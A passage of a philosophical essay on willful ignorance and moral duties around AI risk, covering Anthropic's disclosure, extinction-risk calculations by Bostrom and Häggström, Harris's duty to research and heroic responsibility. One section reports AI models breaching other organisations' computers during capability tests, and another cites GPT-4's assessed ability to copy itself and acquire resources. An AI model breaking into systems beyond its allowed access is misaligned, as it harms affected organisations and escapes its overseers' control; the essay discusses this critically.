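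The proposal is far from ready for use in court. Perrier has tested it only in a toy simulation in which two invented firms search 62 made-up documents. He leaves the thresholds open, so someone would still have to decide how much a reasonable company would find out, which is the hardest part of the question. A firm could also keep its scores low by never acquiring good methods, much as Sorensen's heir limited her duties by burning the will. Perrier's response is that a firm should count as negligent if its ability to learn important facts is persistently low.

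### Did Anthropic find out properly or late?

Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 seems at first to be a good example of proper inquiry. The company went through old records and reported breaches by its own models, though the news was bound to embarrass it. Someone who wanted to remain ignorant would not have done this. The disclosure let other companies learn from the breaches and let any organisation that had suffered one look for damage. If firms get more blame for disclosing such incidents than for keeping quiet, they will have the same reason not to look as the charity that never tested the school for lead paint.

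On a less favourable reading, the disclosure shows how long the company went without knowing about the breaches, or without telling anyone. The earliest breach was in April, about three months before the public heard of it. During that time, the affected organisations may have been unable to protect themselves, and the company may have kept running similar tests. A laboratory that tests whether its models can break into computers has an obvious reason to check at once whether they have broken into computers belonging to others.

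The fairer reading depends on when people at Anthropic first had reason to suspect a breach and what they did next. If somebody raised a suspicion in April and a manager told them to leave it alone, the company was willfully blind until July. If the company knew in April, it was not ignorant, and the complaint would be that it kept the breaches secret. If nobody suspected anything until a review in the summer, the company's ignorance was not willful, though the company may well have been negligent in not monitoring its tests more closely.

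The disclosure is some evidence against the worst of these possibilities, since a company that had been avoiding the facts would probably have continued to avoid them. But if the company failed to look in April, investigating promptly in July would not excuse that failure. Similarly, the doctor in Holly Smith's example would deserve credit for finally reading his journal, but reading it would not undo the damage to the baby's eyes.

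### Knowing the risk and going ahead

The leaders of the main AI companies cannot claim to be unaware of existential risk in general, and most do not try to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2023, he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström concludes that ignorance does not explain why they keep building more powerful systems.

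Steps 2 and 3 of the main argument, which concern when ignorance is an excuse, therefore do not apply to them. A landlord who reads the report, tells the newspapers that his building may burn down and keeps letting the flats has not chosen ignorance, though people can accuse him of endangering his tenants.

Häggström illustrates this complaint with a story about a man riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström argues that a company about to release a very advanced AI model is in a worse position than the driver, because nobody can give it a reliable figure for the risk, and it is endangering eight billion people rather than four people, without asking their permission.

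Häggström acknowledges that the comparison leaves out the good the AI might do, which is likely to be worth more than five minutes. People may also die because of a delay if AI would have helped to cure their diseases. Aaronson has said he would accept an extinction risk of up to 2 per cent, because AI might also save humanity from other threats. Häggström uses Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk a person would accept. He does not give his own, but says it is far below his estimate of the present risk.

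He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of causing human extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. So a company judging whether its next model is acceptable has to consider what other companies are releasing and what it plans to release itself in the following years.

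Consent is harder to apply than the taxi story suggests. If every person on earth could veto a risky technology, there would be no new technology, but without a veto, some people will face risks they never agreed to. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters are well informed. This seems a reasonable standard for a risk to everybody, though elections are national, and voters in one country cannot consent for the rest of the world.

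AI companies often argue that if they stopped, a more careless rival would build the same thing. Häggström says this explains their behaviour without excusing it. It could be an excuse if it were true, since making a disaster less likely does some good. But whether a company is more careful than its rivals, and whether its progress makes them hurry, are factual questions that it has a strong motive not to examine closely. Someone who admits the general risk may therefore still be willfully ignorant about the claim that is supposed to justify taking that risk.

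An honest inquiry can also stop too soon. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but the report on their work called further research "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb in July 1945 with the doubt unresolved. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. It also wrote that the risks needed further research, but it released the model. Both groups investigated the danger and were candid about their doubts, but one can still object that they went ahead before resolving them.

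### What must an employee find out?

An engineer at an AI company may be one of very few people in a position to notice that something is wrong. She therefore has a stronger duty to follow up a worrying result than the company's catering staff or most government officials, who have never seen it. She does not have to investigate every project at the company, but it is reasonable to expect her to pursue doubts about her own work and report them to someone who can act on them.

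Perrier describes a data scientist who notices an anomaly in a drug trial that might be a serious side effect. A simple test would settle it, but her manager, afraid of losing approval for the drug, tells her not to go "chasing statistical ghosts". She has met her duty to inquire, and the company is now willfully blind through its manager. But if she stops there, patients will take the drug without anyone having run the test. That gives her some reason to go over the manager's head, and perhaps outside the company.

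Employees who ask awkward questions about AI risks can face serious consequences. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and Mowshowitz complained in *AI #190* that the company had not given a good explanation. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but employees who don't know them may conclude that asking such questions is dangerous, and some of them will stop.

The fear of losing a job can partly excuse an employee who keeps quiet, as a smuggler's threat excuses the driver who does not look in the boot. It does not excuse the company that causes the fear. Executives who make it risky to bring them bad news can later truthfully say that nobody told them. They are much like Maurice Stans, the finance chairman who did not want to know what the $83,000 was for.

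### What must a legislator find out?

Unlike the public, legislators can summon witnesses, pay for research and require companies to hand over information. Governments also asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, so ministers who ignore it, like those who ignored the 1990 climate report, can hardly claim later that nobody warned them.

Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is a real difficulty for a legislator deciding whether to ban a kind of AI system, but less of one for a legislator deciding whether to find out more. A law that required companies to report incidents promptly, or to allow outside testing, would cost relatively little if the danger turned out to be small, and it would produce some of the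 missing evidence. Most measures companies take to manage the risks are still voluntary.

A legislator who relies on AI companies for information is relying on sources with a stake in the legislation. In December 2026, Amodei published an essay on what AI legislation should contain, and OpenAI had by then agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside the company, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Both may be useful. But a company would prefer rules that it can easily follow and its competitors cannot, so legislators need advisers who do not work for any of these companies.

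Limited attention is also a more serious problem for legislators than for Hoes and Gilardi's participants. A committee that spends its whole year on extinction may do nothing about fraud with cloned voices. Some measures address both immediate and long-term risks, since outside testers can look for bias as well as dangerous abilities. When the two compete, a legislator has to compare them, and she can't do that without knowing something about each.

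### What must a member of the public find out?

Most people can do very little about advanced AI. According to Infobae, the AI100 panel found that billions of people already feel its effects but have had almost no say in how companies develop it. In the United States, 17 per cent of the public expects AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years, compared with 56 per cent of experts. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence.

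If a duty to inquire depends on what the inquiry is worth, a nurse with no influence over AI policy has at most a small duty to inquire. She does not need to learn how language models work or form her own estimate of the chance of extinction. Like the villagers below the dam, she can leave most of the work to independent experts if somebody has the job of acting on what they find. Before an election, she might need an hour or two to check whether somebody has that job and what the candidates propose.

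Häggström's argument about consent gives the nurse another reason to find out. A vote has little value as permission if the voters do not know what they are permitting. One uninformed nurse makes no difference, but if nearly everyone declines to learn anything, companies and governments will impose the risk without any real consent, whatever the election results are.

Many people also pay for chatbots, which gives AI companies some of the money they use to build more advanced models. These subscribers therefore contribute to the risk, if there is one, as Hartford's shopper Samuel contributed to the harm at Bethal. But their connection is looser than his, since a subscription pays for many things besides the search for superintelligence, most of them harmless. It seems fair to ask subscribers to know roughly what the company says it is trying to build, particularly if a rival does the same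 job and takes fewer risks.

Learning about AI may also discourage people from acting. Infobae reports that the AI100 panel cites an experiment in which people who heard that AI was replacing jobs took less part in politics. This doesn't mean the public is better off uninformed, but a campaigner who wants people to meet their duty to find out might do well to tell them both the bad news and whom they can write to about it.

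## Is there a duty to help bring about beneficial technologies?

Suppose the director of a small drug company receives a report from her laboratory about a compound the company dropped years ago. The compound may slow a fatal kidney disease, but a proper trial would cost most of a year's profit. She guesses what the report recommends and leaves it unread in a drawer. Patients keep dying, and she can truthfully say that she didn't know her company could have helped them.

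Her excuse is no better than the landlord's. By Step 1 of the main argument, the disease gave her a reason to help whether or not she read the report. She stayed ignorant to avoid a burden. If ignoring a danger does not excuse people, neither does ignoring a cure they could develop.

But she may owe the patients less than the landlord owed his tenants. He had to keep the flats safe because he rented them out. She didn't cause the disease and has promised the patients nothing, so her ability to help may be the only ground for a duty. The argument about ignorance doesn't show how strong that ground is.

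The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the duty to help bring about beneficial technologies is very strong. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Fortune (2023) quotes, he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) also quotes him as writing that AI can save lives "if we let it". Nordmann had complained years earlier about similar accusations in the debate over ageing.

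Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The first question damages his argument less than it seems to, because halting the most capable general-purpose systems would also prevent any medical advances they might have produced, but the second is harder for him to answer.

### Harris's case for research

In *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005), the bioethicist John Harris argues that people ought to support medical research and sometimes take part in it as subjects. He limits this duty to well-designed research with a reasonable prospect of preventing serious harm or bringing significant benefits, and he says the burden on each person must be proportionate.

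Harris's first argument is from beneficence, the duty to help people in need. He says that anyone who can prevent serious harm without an unreasonable burden should do so, and that anyone who doesn't accepts responsibility for the harm. Relieving a disease often requires research, so he argues that people should support it by funding it, voting for it or taking part in studies.

His second argument appeals to fairness. Nearly everyone in a rich country has benefited from vaccines, antibiotics and clean water, and hardly anyone intends to refuse the next advance. A person who takes these benefits and contributes nothing free rides on those who did contribute.

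Suppose a hospital asks a woman who hates needles for a blood sample to study a disease that nobody she knows is likely to get. Harris thinks she ought to give it unless she has a good reason not to, such as having just been through several burdensome trials. He compares taking part in research to jury service, which also takes up people's time for the sake of a public good, and which British courts can fine people for missing. He thinks compulsion might sometimes be justified for research too, though not as a first resort.

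Many people would resist compulsion because of what researchers have done, and Harris accepts that their suspicion is well founded. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left 412 poor African American men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972 to see how the disease developed, even after doctors knew that penicillin worked. His argument at least rules out studies like that one, because the burden on the men was grossly disproportionate.

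### Have people already paid?

The philosopher Iain Brassington replied to Harris in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*. One of his objections is that patients are not free riders, because they pay for medical benefits through taxes or insurance. Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, answer that somebody who pays 50p for a £10 ride still takes advantage of the other passengers. They add that each person owes a fair share of what research needs, and that money can't always secure enough volunteers.

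Chan and Harris add an example about a beach where everyone has paid for a lifeguard, but he has wandered off. If a swimmer is drowning, the people on the beach can't excuse themselves by saying that they have paid. This is true, but it has little to do with fairness. They ought to help because the swimmer is drowning, and they would have the same reason if nobody had hired a lifeguard. Chan and Harris concede that an adequate payment might be enough if fairness were the only ground for the duty, so their argument depends a good deal on beneficence.

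Brassington objects to the argument from beneficence on the grounds that there are other ways to rescue people, some of them more urgent. A donation to famine relief helps somebody who is hungry today, while research may help somebody decades from now, or nobody. Chan and Harris reply that research can also save people who are already alive but not yet ill. And one duty does not cancel another. A volunteer who passes a drowning child on her way to a research appointment should save the child, but she can still go to the laboratory the next day.

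This is a good reply, but it makes research one worthy cause among many. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* accepts that research is an important social good but holds that Harris has shown at most an imperfect duty to take part, which leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. On this view, someone who gives generously to famine relief but never volunteers for a drug trial may have done nothing wrong.

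Brassington (2011), in *Defending the Duty to Research?*, still found the defence too weak. *Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* tries to avoid the dispute by basing the duty on what people would agree to if they thought about their mutual need for medicine. Nobody knows what care they will need, and good care depends on continuing research, so everyone has a reason to accept a share of the work. This seems a better basis for fairness than gratitude for past advances. But people might well agree to fund research through taxes and pay volunteers properly, in which case the woman who hates needles would not have to give blood.

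The director has less choice than most people because nobody else has the compound. An imperfect duty to support good causes becomes more demanding when only one person can help, as it does for somebody walking alone past the drowning child in Singer's pond example.

### Is preventing a cure a form of murder?

Chan and Harris hold that failing to prevent harm is as reprehensible as causing it, because the harm occurs either way. If they are right, anyone who buys a new car instead of funding research that would have saved a life is as bad as a killer, which few people can believe. The director who leaves the report unread does wrong, but poisoning her patients would be much worse. Failing to help can be wrong even if it is not as bad as killing, so the duty to help does not depend on treating the two alike.

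Andreessen was complaining about people who stop others from helping, which is harder to defend than failing to help. Suppose a man is drowning, a swimmer runs to save him, and somebody on the beach holds her back. If the man dies, many people would say that whoever held her back killed him. A government that banned a safe and effective vaccine for no good reason would be open to a similar charge.

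Now suppose the rescuer plans to drive a speedboat through a crowd of bathers. Someone who stops her may be protecting the bathers, even if the man then drowns. Whether it is wrong to slow a technology therefore depends on the risk to other people, which Andreessen leaves out when he speaks of "murder".

The difference between harming and failing to help is also a reason not to rush the release of a technology. If killing a bather is worse than letting a drowning man die, a rescuer needs a better justification than being as likely to save the man as to kill the bather. The same is true of a company that wants to release a technology that might kill people who never asked for it.

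### Ten trillion lives a second

A larger argument for speed concerns people who do not exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes that it contains about 10^13 stars and that 10^10 people could live around each, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. Every second of delay in settling these stars would then lose the potential for more than ten trillion (10^13) lives. If computers could run simulated minds, he estimates, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

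Utilitarians think people ought to produce as much well-being as possible. Bostrom argues that they should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology, even though their goal might seem to favor speed above all. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a small part of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one percent of a billion years is ten million.

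One might object that a delay can't wrong people who will never exist, and it is also hard to say that it wrongs those born after it. Bostrom points out that any choice that greatly affects the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so who comes to exist. A woman born in 2100 could not complain that her life would have been better if scientists had hurried in 2030, because if they had, she would probably never have been born.

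The utilitarian can reply that a loss may be bad even if it wrongs nobody, but this doesn't help people who want to hurry. Bostrom's figures apply only if we count possible lives, and if we do count them, we should put safety first, for the reason he gives. The best case for speed therefore has to rest on people who are already alive.

### What does a year's delay cost?

About 60 million people die each year in a world of 8 billion. Suppose a new technology would prevent a fraction *f* of those deaths but might also kill everyone. A year's delay costs 60*f* million lives. If the extra year lowers the chance of everyone dying by *d*, it saves 8 billion × *d* lives on average. The cost and the benefit are equal when

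*d* = (60 million × *f*) ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075*f*

which is 0.75*f* percentage points.

| Share of deaths prevented | Lives lost in a year's delay | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| Half | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| One in ten | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| One in a hundred | 600,000 | 0.0075 points |

If delaying a technology by a year for safety research would reduce the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 4.8 per cent, the delay would save 16 million lives on average. It would be worthwhile if the technology would prevent a tenth of each year's deaths, but not if it would prevent half.

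This calculation leaves out future generations. Counting them, as *Astronomical Waste* does, makes a very small reduction in risk worth a very long delay.

It also leaves out how long and how well people would live. If the technology gave each person it saved another 10 years, while extinction cost each person 40, the break-even figure would fall to about 0.19*f* points. If the technology made old people young again, they would lose about as much by dying as anyone else, and the figure would stay near 0.75*f*. A technology that also made life much better for people who were not about to die would strengthen the case for speed.

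The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows *f*. Someone who thinks 0 and 0.6 equally likely can use the average, 0.3, and get a break-even figure of 0.225 points. But one person may reasonably put *f* near 1 and another near 0.01, and their break-even figures will differ about a hundredfold. The calculation also assumes that delay makes people safer, which it might not.

### Surgery for everyone

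*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a much more detailed version of the calculation above, and also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day.

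His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years. When *x* is the chance that it kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 - *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people would live for 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

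People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's second model finds the delay that gives people now alive the longest lives on average, depending on the risk at the start and how fast it falls:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
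| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year reduces it by 2 percentage points. But in the model, each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and four out of five of those who died would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch. This loss also equals 2 points, so there is little to gain from waiting. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the first year reduces it by 5 points, and waiting is clearly better. In the model, the best time to launch is then after 9.4 years, when the risk would be about 19 per cent.

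The 2.5 per cent figure is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with 40 years left have the same chance of dying every year, but most people are young enough to be very unlikely to die this year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, people in the example would lose about 0.6 points by waiting the first year, instead of 2, and would do better to wait considerably longer than eight months. The error shrinks over longer delays, as the people now alive grow old.

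If the risk is 50 per cent and isn't falling, discounting the future by 3 per cent a year changes the best choice in Bostrom's model from launching at once to never launching. If safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

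He also models safety tests, which let people launch sooner if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while in another it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2. People are better off with the tests in both scenarios. Like the council's survey of its dam, the tests are useful only if those in charge will act on the results.

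### Who agreed to the operation?

A patient with heart disease can decide about her own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which Häggström thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He thinks ordinary people would not accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

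The patients would also disagree with one another. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, which surprised Binder, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

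Häggström also complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom himself did so much to establish. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But a critic in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to remember the surgery analogy and forget how much the calculation assumes away. This is a fair worry, since a figure such as 97 per cent is much easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it.

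Bostrom has a strong reply to people who want to stop AI altogether. A pause might come too early, leaving people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. Development might move to a less careful country or into the military. Computers might keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. If a pause makes the danger worse, people lose the benefits of the technology without becoming any safer.

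### Would the benefits arrive?

All these calculations assume that superintelligence would save many lives. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft from Stellenbosch University, questions this assumption. It argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of. Bats, bees and chimpanzees are each good at different things, and an ability that helps one animal may be useless to another. Enthusiasts therefore need to specify which abilities a problem such as climate change requires, but they rarely do. The draft concludes that the promised benefits are too uncertain to justify substantial risks.

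Its evidence about the weaknesses of AI systems will date quickly because the systems keep changing, but its demand for details will stay relevant for longer. Anyone who claims that superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, for example, should be able to say which deaths and how.

Superintelligence could also take time to help. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, discusses the objection that scientists need observations as well as intelligence, and some observations take a long time to make. He expects superintelligence to remove many of these bottlenecks, though new ones would appear. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments usually need lengthy trials and must then reach patients around the world. So *f* could be small in the first years after a launch even if it later became large, though delaying the launch would postpone the later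 benefits too.

Nobody can reliably foresee the harm either. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that in 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Useful research can surprise people too. Nielsen's earlier essay mentions scientists who accidentally made the mousepox virus more deadly. It also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that with technology "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

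Inaction has unforeseeable effects as well. A country that abandons vaccine research may suffer an epidemic that nobody predicted, so uncertainty can't be a reason to stop all research. It is still a better reason for caution about technologies that might kill everyone than about a new kidney drug, because people can usually resume paused research but can't undo human extinction.

### Research, fund, stand aside or hurry?

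Harris's arguments best support a duty to fund research, which most people can fulfil through their taxes. This spreads the cost fairly and leaves people free to support other causes. The duty to take part in research is weaker, though someone asked by a hospital for leftover tissue would need a good reason to refuse, since giving it would hardly burden them. Few people have the skills to do the research, and whether those who do should give up other plans for it depends on how much they can be morally required to sacrifice.

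The duty not to obstruct useful technology is stricter, because obstruction takes away help that others were willing to give. It still has exceptions, as the speedboat example shows. A person who wants to slow a technology should have evidence that it endangers others, and should also find out what harm the delay would do. A campaigner's refusal to find out how many patients are waiting for a treatment is no better than an executive's refusal to look into its side effects.

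People have a duty to hurry only when delay would achieve little. If the director's company could start its trial this year or in five years, and nobody would learn anything useful by waiting, it should start this year. It should still run the trial, because the trial protects patients from a drug that might harm them.

The arguments do not establish a duty to hurry the development of superintelligence. Delay might lead to fewer deaths or more, depending on figures nobody knows, and a company that hurries puts people at risk without their agreement. Those who favour speed and those who favour delay both have a reason to fund safety research. In Bostrom's model, if the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years when the risk falls by a tenth each year and 1.7 years when it falls by nine-tenths. Someone impatient for a cure should therefore want safety research to go quickly.

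The director can do her duty without risking her company. She has to read the report, and if she is unwilling to pay for a trial, she should let another company run one.

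## Does taking responsibility for a problem mean working on it?

Suppose the director of the drug company reads the report on the kidney compound and hands the trial to another company, which also shelves the compound. Most people would say she has done her part, but under what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls heroic responsibility, she still has work to do because the patients are no better off.

### Whatever happens, it's your fault

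The idea comes from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which retells J. K. Rowling's stories with a scientifically minded Harry. Bullies at the school are attacking girls, and Hermione thinks the responsible thing is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her deal with it. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility*, a page on an online forum about reasoning, quotes Harry's reply: "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". In his view, Hermione can't excuse herself by saying that she followed the rules, that a teacher was in charge or that she tried her best. He thinks her job isn't finished until the girls are permanently safe.

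A post on the same forum in November 2025 gives a more everyday example. A car dealership sells a car with a faulty part. The sales department passes the complaint to the lawyers, who pass it to the garage, which can't find a replacement and passes it back. No department has the job of sorting this out, so the owner has to, because he loses money if nobody does. If an employee fails to send out the adverts, the owner has to get the employee to do it or find somebody else. If he hires an agency and it fails, he has to chase it. He can delegate any of these tasks, as long as he makes sure that somebody does them.

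Several readers objected that this is not heroic, since running the business is already the owner's job. The idea becomes demanding when applied to someone without such a role, such as a junior lawyer who sees the complaint being passed around and pesters the heads of department until one of them takes it. Her only reason to step in is that nobody else will. If that is enough to oblige her, then anyone who looks into a problem and finds it neglected must start working on it.

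The account of blame in Harry's speech can't be right. Suppose Hermione tells McGonagall, who promises to patrol the corridors and doesn't. McGonagall is at fault, and Hermione may be blameless if she had no reason to doubt the promise. Harry doesn't allow for the epistemic condition or for anyone else's failures. But his advice is more useful for deciding what to do next. If Hermione followed it, she would go back a week later and ask whether the girls are safe, when she might otherwise have been satisfied with reporting the matter.

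### The clerk who read the cargo records

People who discuss heroic responsibility sometimes cite E. D. Morel, who in 1891, at eighteen, became a clerk at the Liverpool shipping line Elder Dempster. One of its subsidiaries carried all the cargo to and from the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa that King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own possession. Morel spoke French, so the firm sent him to Belgium every few weeks to supervise the ships. According to The Brussels Times' *The men who exposed the horrors of Leopold’s Congo*, the ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly army officers, firearms and ammunition.

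According to Vanderstraeten's *Morel (Edmund Deville)* (2015), an entry in a Belgian biographical dictionary, Morel then read every public document he could find and checked the Congo's exports and budgets. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber and ivory, and that only forced labour could explain this. In a 1904 book, he gave figures for the four years from 1899. The Congo had exported goods worth about £7.4 million and imported goods worth £3.5 million. But £2.6 million of the imports were supplies for the administration or pay for soldiers and hired workers, which left only £0.9 million to pay for everything the Congo had sent to Europe.

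The Brussels Times presents this deduction as a flash of insight in 1897 or 1898. Vanderstraeten describes a slower process, which is easier to believe, because in July 1897 Morel was still writing sympathetically about the Belgians' work in the Congo. The Aborigines' Protection Society, a British campaign group, had already been complaining since 1893, but Morel added an argument that people could check without going to Africa.

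According to his admirers, Morel first took his findings to his employer, Sir Alfred Jones, who went to Brussels and returned saying King Leopold had promised reforms and needed time. Hermione might have left it there. Morel published six unsigned articles about the Congo in the second half of 1900 and left the firm in 1901. Vanderstraeten says he chose to leave, but AIM25's archive catalogue entry, *MOREL, Edmund Dene, 1873-1924, MP*, says he was forced to resign. In 1903, he founded his own newspaper. Roger Casement, the British consul in the Congo, spent more than three months interviewing survivors, and the report he published in February 1904 confirmed Morel's accusations. A month later, Morel founded the Congo Reform Association, and by 1907 campaigners were holding nearly 300 protest meetings a year in the British Isles. In 1908, Leopold gave up the territory and Belgium annexed it.

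Morel noticed something, looked into it and then worked on it for more than a decade. That doesn't mean everyone in his position had to do the same. He knew the languages, had the records and had years of practice as a journalist. He had started as a clerk on £70 a year, but his evening journalism eventually brought in about £1,000, so he could afford to leave. A clerk who wrote badly and had no other income might have done enough by sending the figures to the Aborigines' Protection Society.

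Morel's campaign stopped Leopold's agents from holding women hostage to make their husbands collect rubber. But The Brussels Times reports that the high death rate continued for more than ten years under Belgian rule, and forced labour for even longer. Morel closed his association in 1913. By Harry's standard he failed, though nobody would say that the later deaths were his fault.

His campaign also shows a danger in being determined to win. Morel began by checking the figures more carefully than anyone else. Vanderstraeten says he hardly ever made an accusation lightly, but came to dismiss evidence in the Congo government's favour without examining it, and to despise Belgians in general. Morel never claimed that officials cut off people's hands as a punishment for collecting too little rubber, but he did nothing to correct those who believed it.

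### Can anyone live by it?

The obvious objection to heroic responsibility is that it is impossible to fulfill. Nobody is going to solve most of the world's problems, so if a person must solve whatever others leave unsolved, she must solve nearly everything.

Defenders reply that people choose which problems to take on. The owner of the dealership has to deal with every obstacle to selling his own cars, including other people's mistakes, but he needn't rescue the dealership across the road. This limit makes heroic responsibility possible to live by, but it also means that the idea covers only how people should work on problems they have already taken on. Another argument is needed to show that someone who has just learned of a problem should take it on.

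Another worry is that people will attempt too much. One critic argues that a hundred people can solve a problem if each solves 1 per cent of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent of it remains. People who feel that everything depends on them may also cut corners, wear themselves out, or leave a useful job because it will never solve the whole problem. People with anxiety often already blame themselves for things they couldn't have prevented, and Harry's speech implies that they are right to do so.

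Suppose a nurse suspects that a doctor has made the wrong diagnosis. He usually knows more medicine than she does, so she would do better to ask him what symptoms to expect if he is right than to fight him over it. She spends hours at the bedside and he doesn't, so she can watch for those symptoms and raise the alarm if she sees different ones. Some defenders of heroic responsibility say this is exactly what they mean, since a hero uses whatever works, including other people's expertise. But Harry's speech doesn't help a tired nurse decide when to trust the doctor.

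People can also use the idea against others. One member of the forum described a friend who threatened suicide and told him that if her life was ruined, it would be his fault for not doing enough. Harry's speech gave him no answer, because by its standard her pressure on him would be just another excuse. He got away only by deciding that he had already helped her a great deal and was not responsible for her life. Others replied that this was emotional blackmail, and that people have to choose this responsibility, so nobody can impose it on them. They are right about the version in which people choose, but not about Harry's. Her threats still called for a response, but finding her professional help would have been better than accepting the blame.

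People with bad judgement can also take up causes. A treasurer who is certain that his charity will save thousands of lives may decide that the rule requiring two signatures on a cheque is only an obstacle. Defenders insist that heroic responsibility stays within ordinary moral limits. Harry says only that following the rules is no excuse for failing, and doesn't say that Hermione may break them. But someone who has just been told there are no excuses could easily miss the difference.

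Many people would rather support someone else's work than lead their own. They can still take responsibility for the part they do, and Morel could have achieved little without them. Missionaries sent him documents, Casement supplied the testimony, and the Liverpool merchant John Holt took the matter to the city's chamber of commerce. The history *British Humanitarianism and the Congo Reform Movement* argues that the movement increasingly became an organised international campaign with help from government officials, although people often credit a few individuals, Morel above all.

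### May people choose whom to help?

If heroic responsibility can't show who has to start working on a problem, older ideas about duty may do better. Harris's critics relied on one of them, the imperfect duty, which leaves people some choice in how they help. It comes from Immanuel Kant, who asked whether a person could consistently want everyone to act on the same principle she does. Someone whose principle is never to help anyone can't consistently want this, because she will need help herself one day, so it is wrong to adopt that principle. But Galvin points out in *Kant on Imperfect Duties* that Kant doesn't say which principle to adopt instead, which leaves open whom people must help and how much.

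The philosopher Thomas Hill defended a reading of the duty to help on which a person may decline to help on a particular occasion, even if she simply doesn't feel like it, provided she is prepared to help on others. This suits unsolved problems quite well, since the woman who read about flood defences and never about epidemics could likewise choose what to work on without having to prove that floods are worse.

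It fits emergencies poorly, since having helped a stranger yesterday doesn't permit someone to leave a child to drown today. Many of Kant's readers have therefore tried to explain why people have less choice in emergencies. Part of the explanation may be that nobody else can help, just as the drug company's director had less choice because nobody else had the compound. If so, people may also have little choice about whether to work on a badly neglected problem.

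### What if other people do nothing?

Suppose the council that owns an old earth dam goes bankrupt. A survey shows that the dam is failing, and the 200 households below it have to find £50,000 to strengthen it, or £250 each. If 120 households refuse to pay, the other 80 have to pay £625 each.

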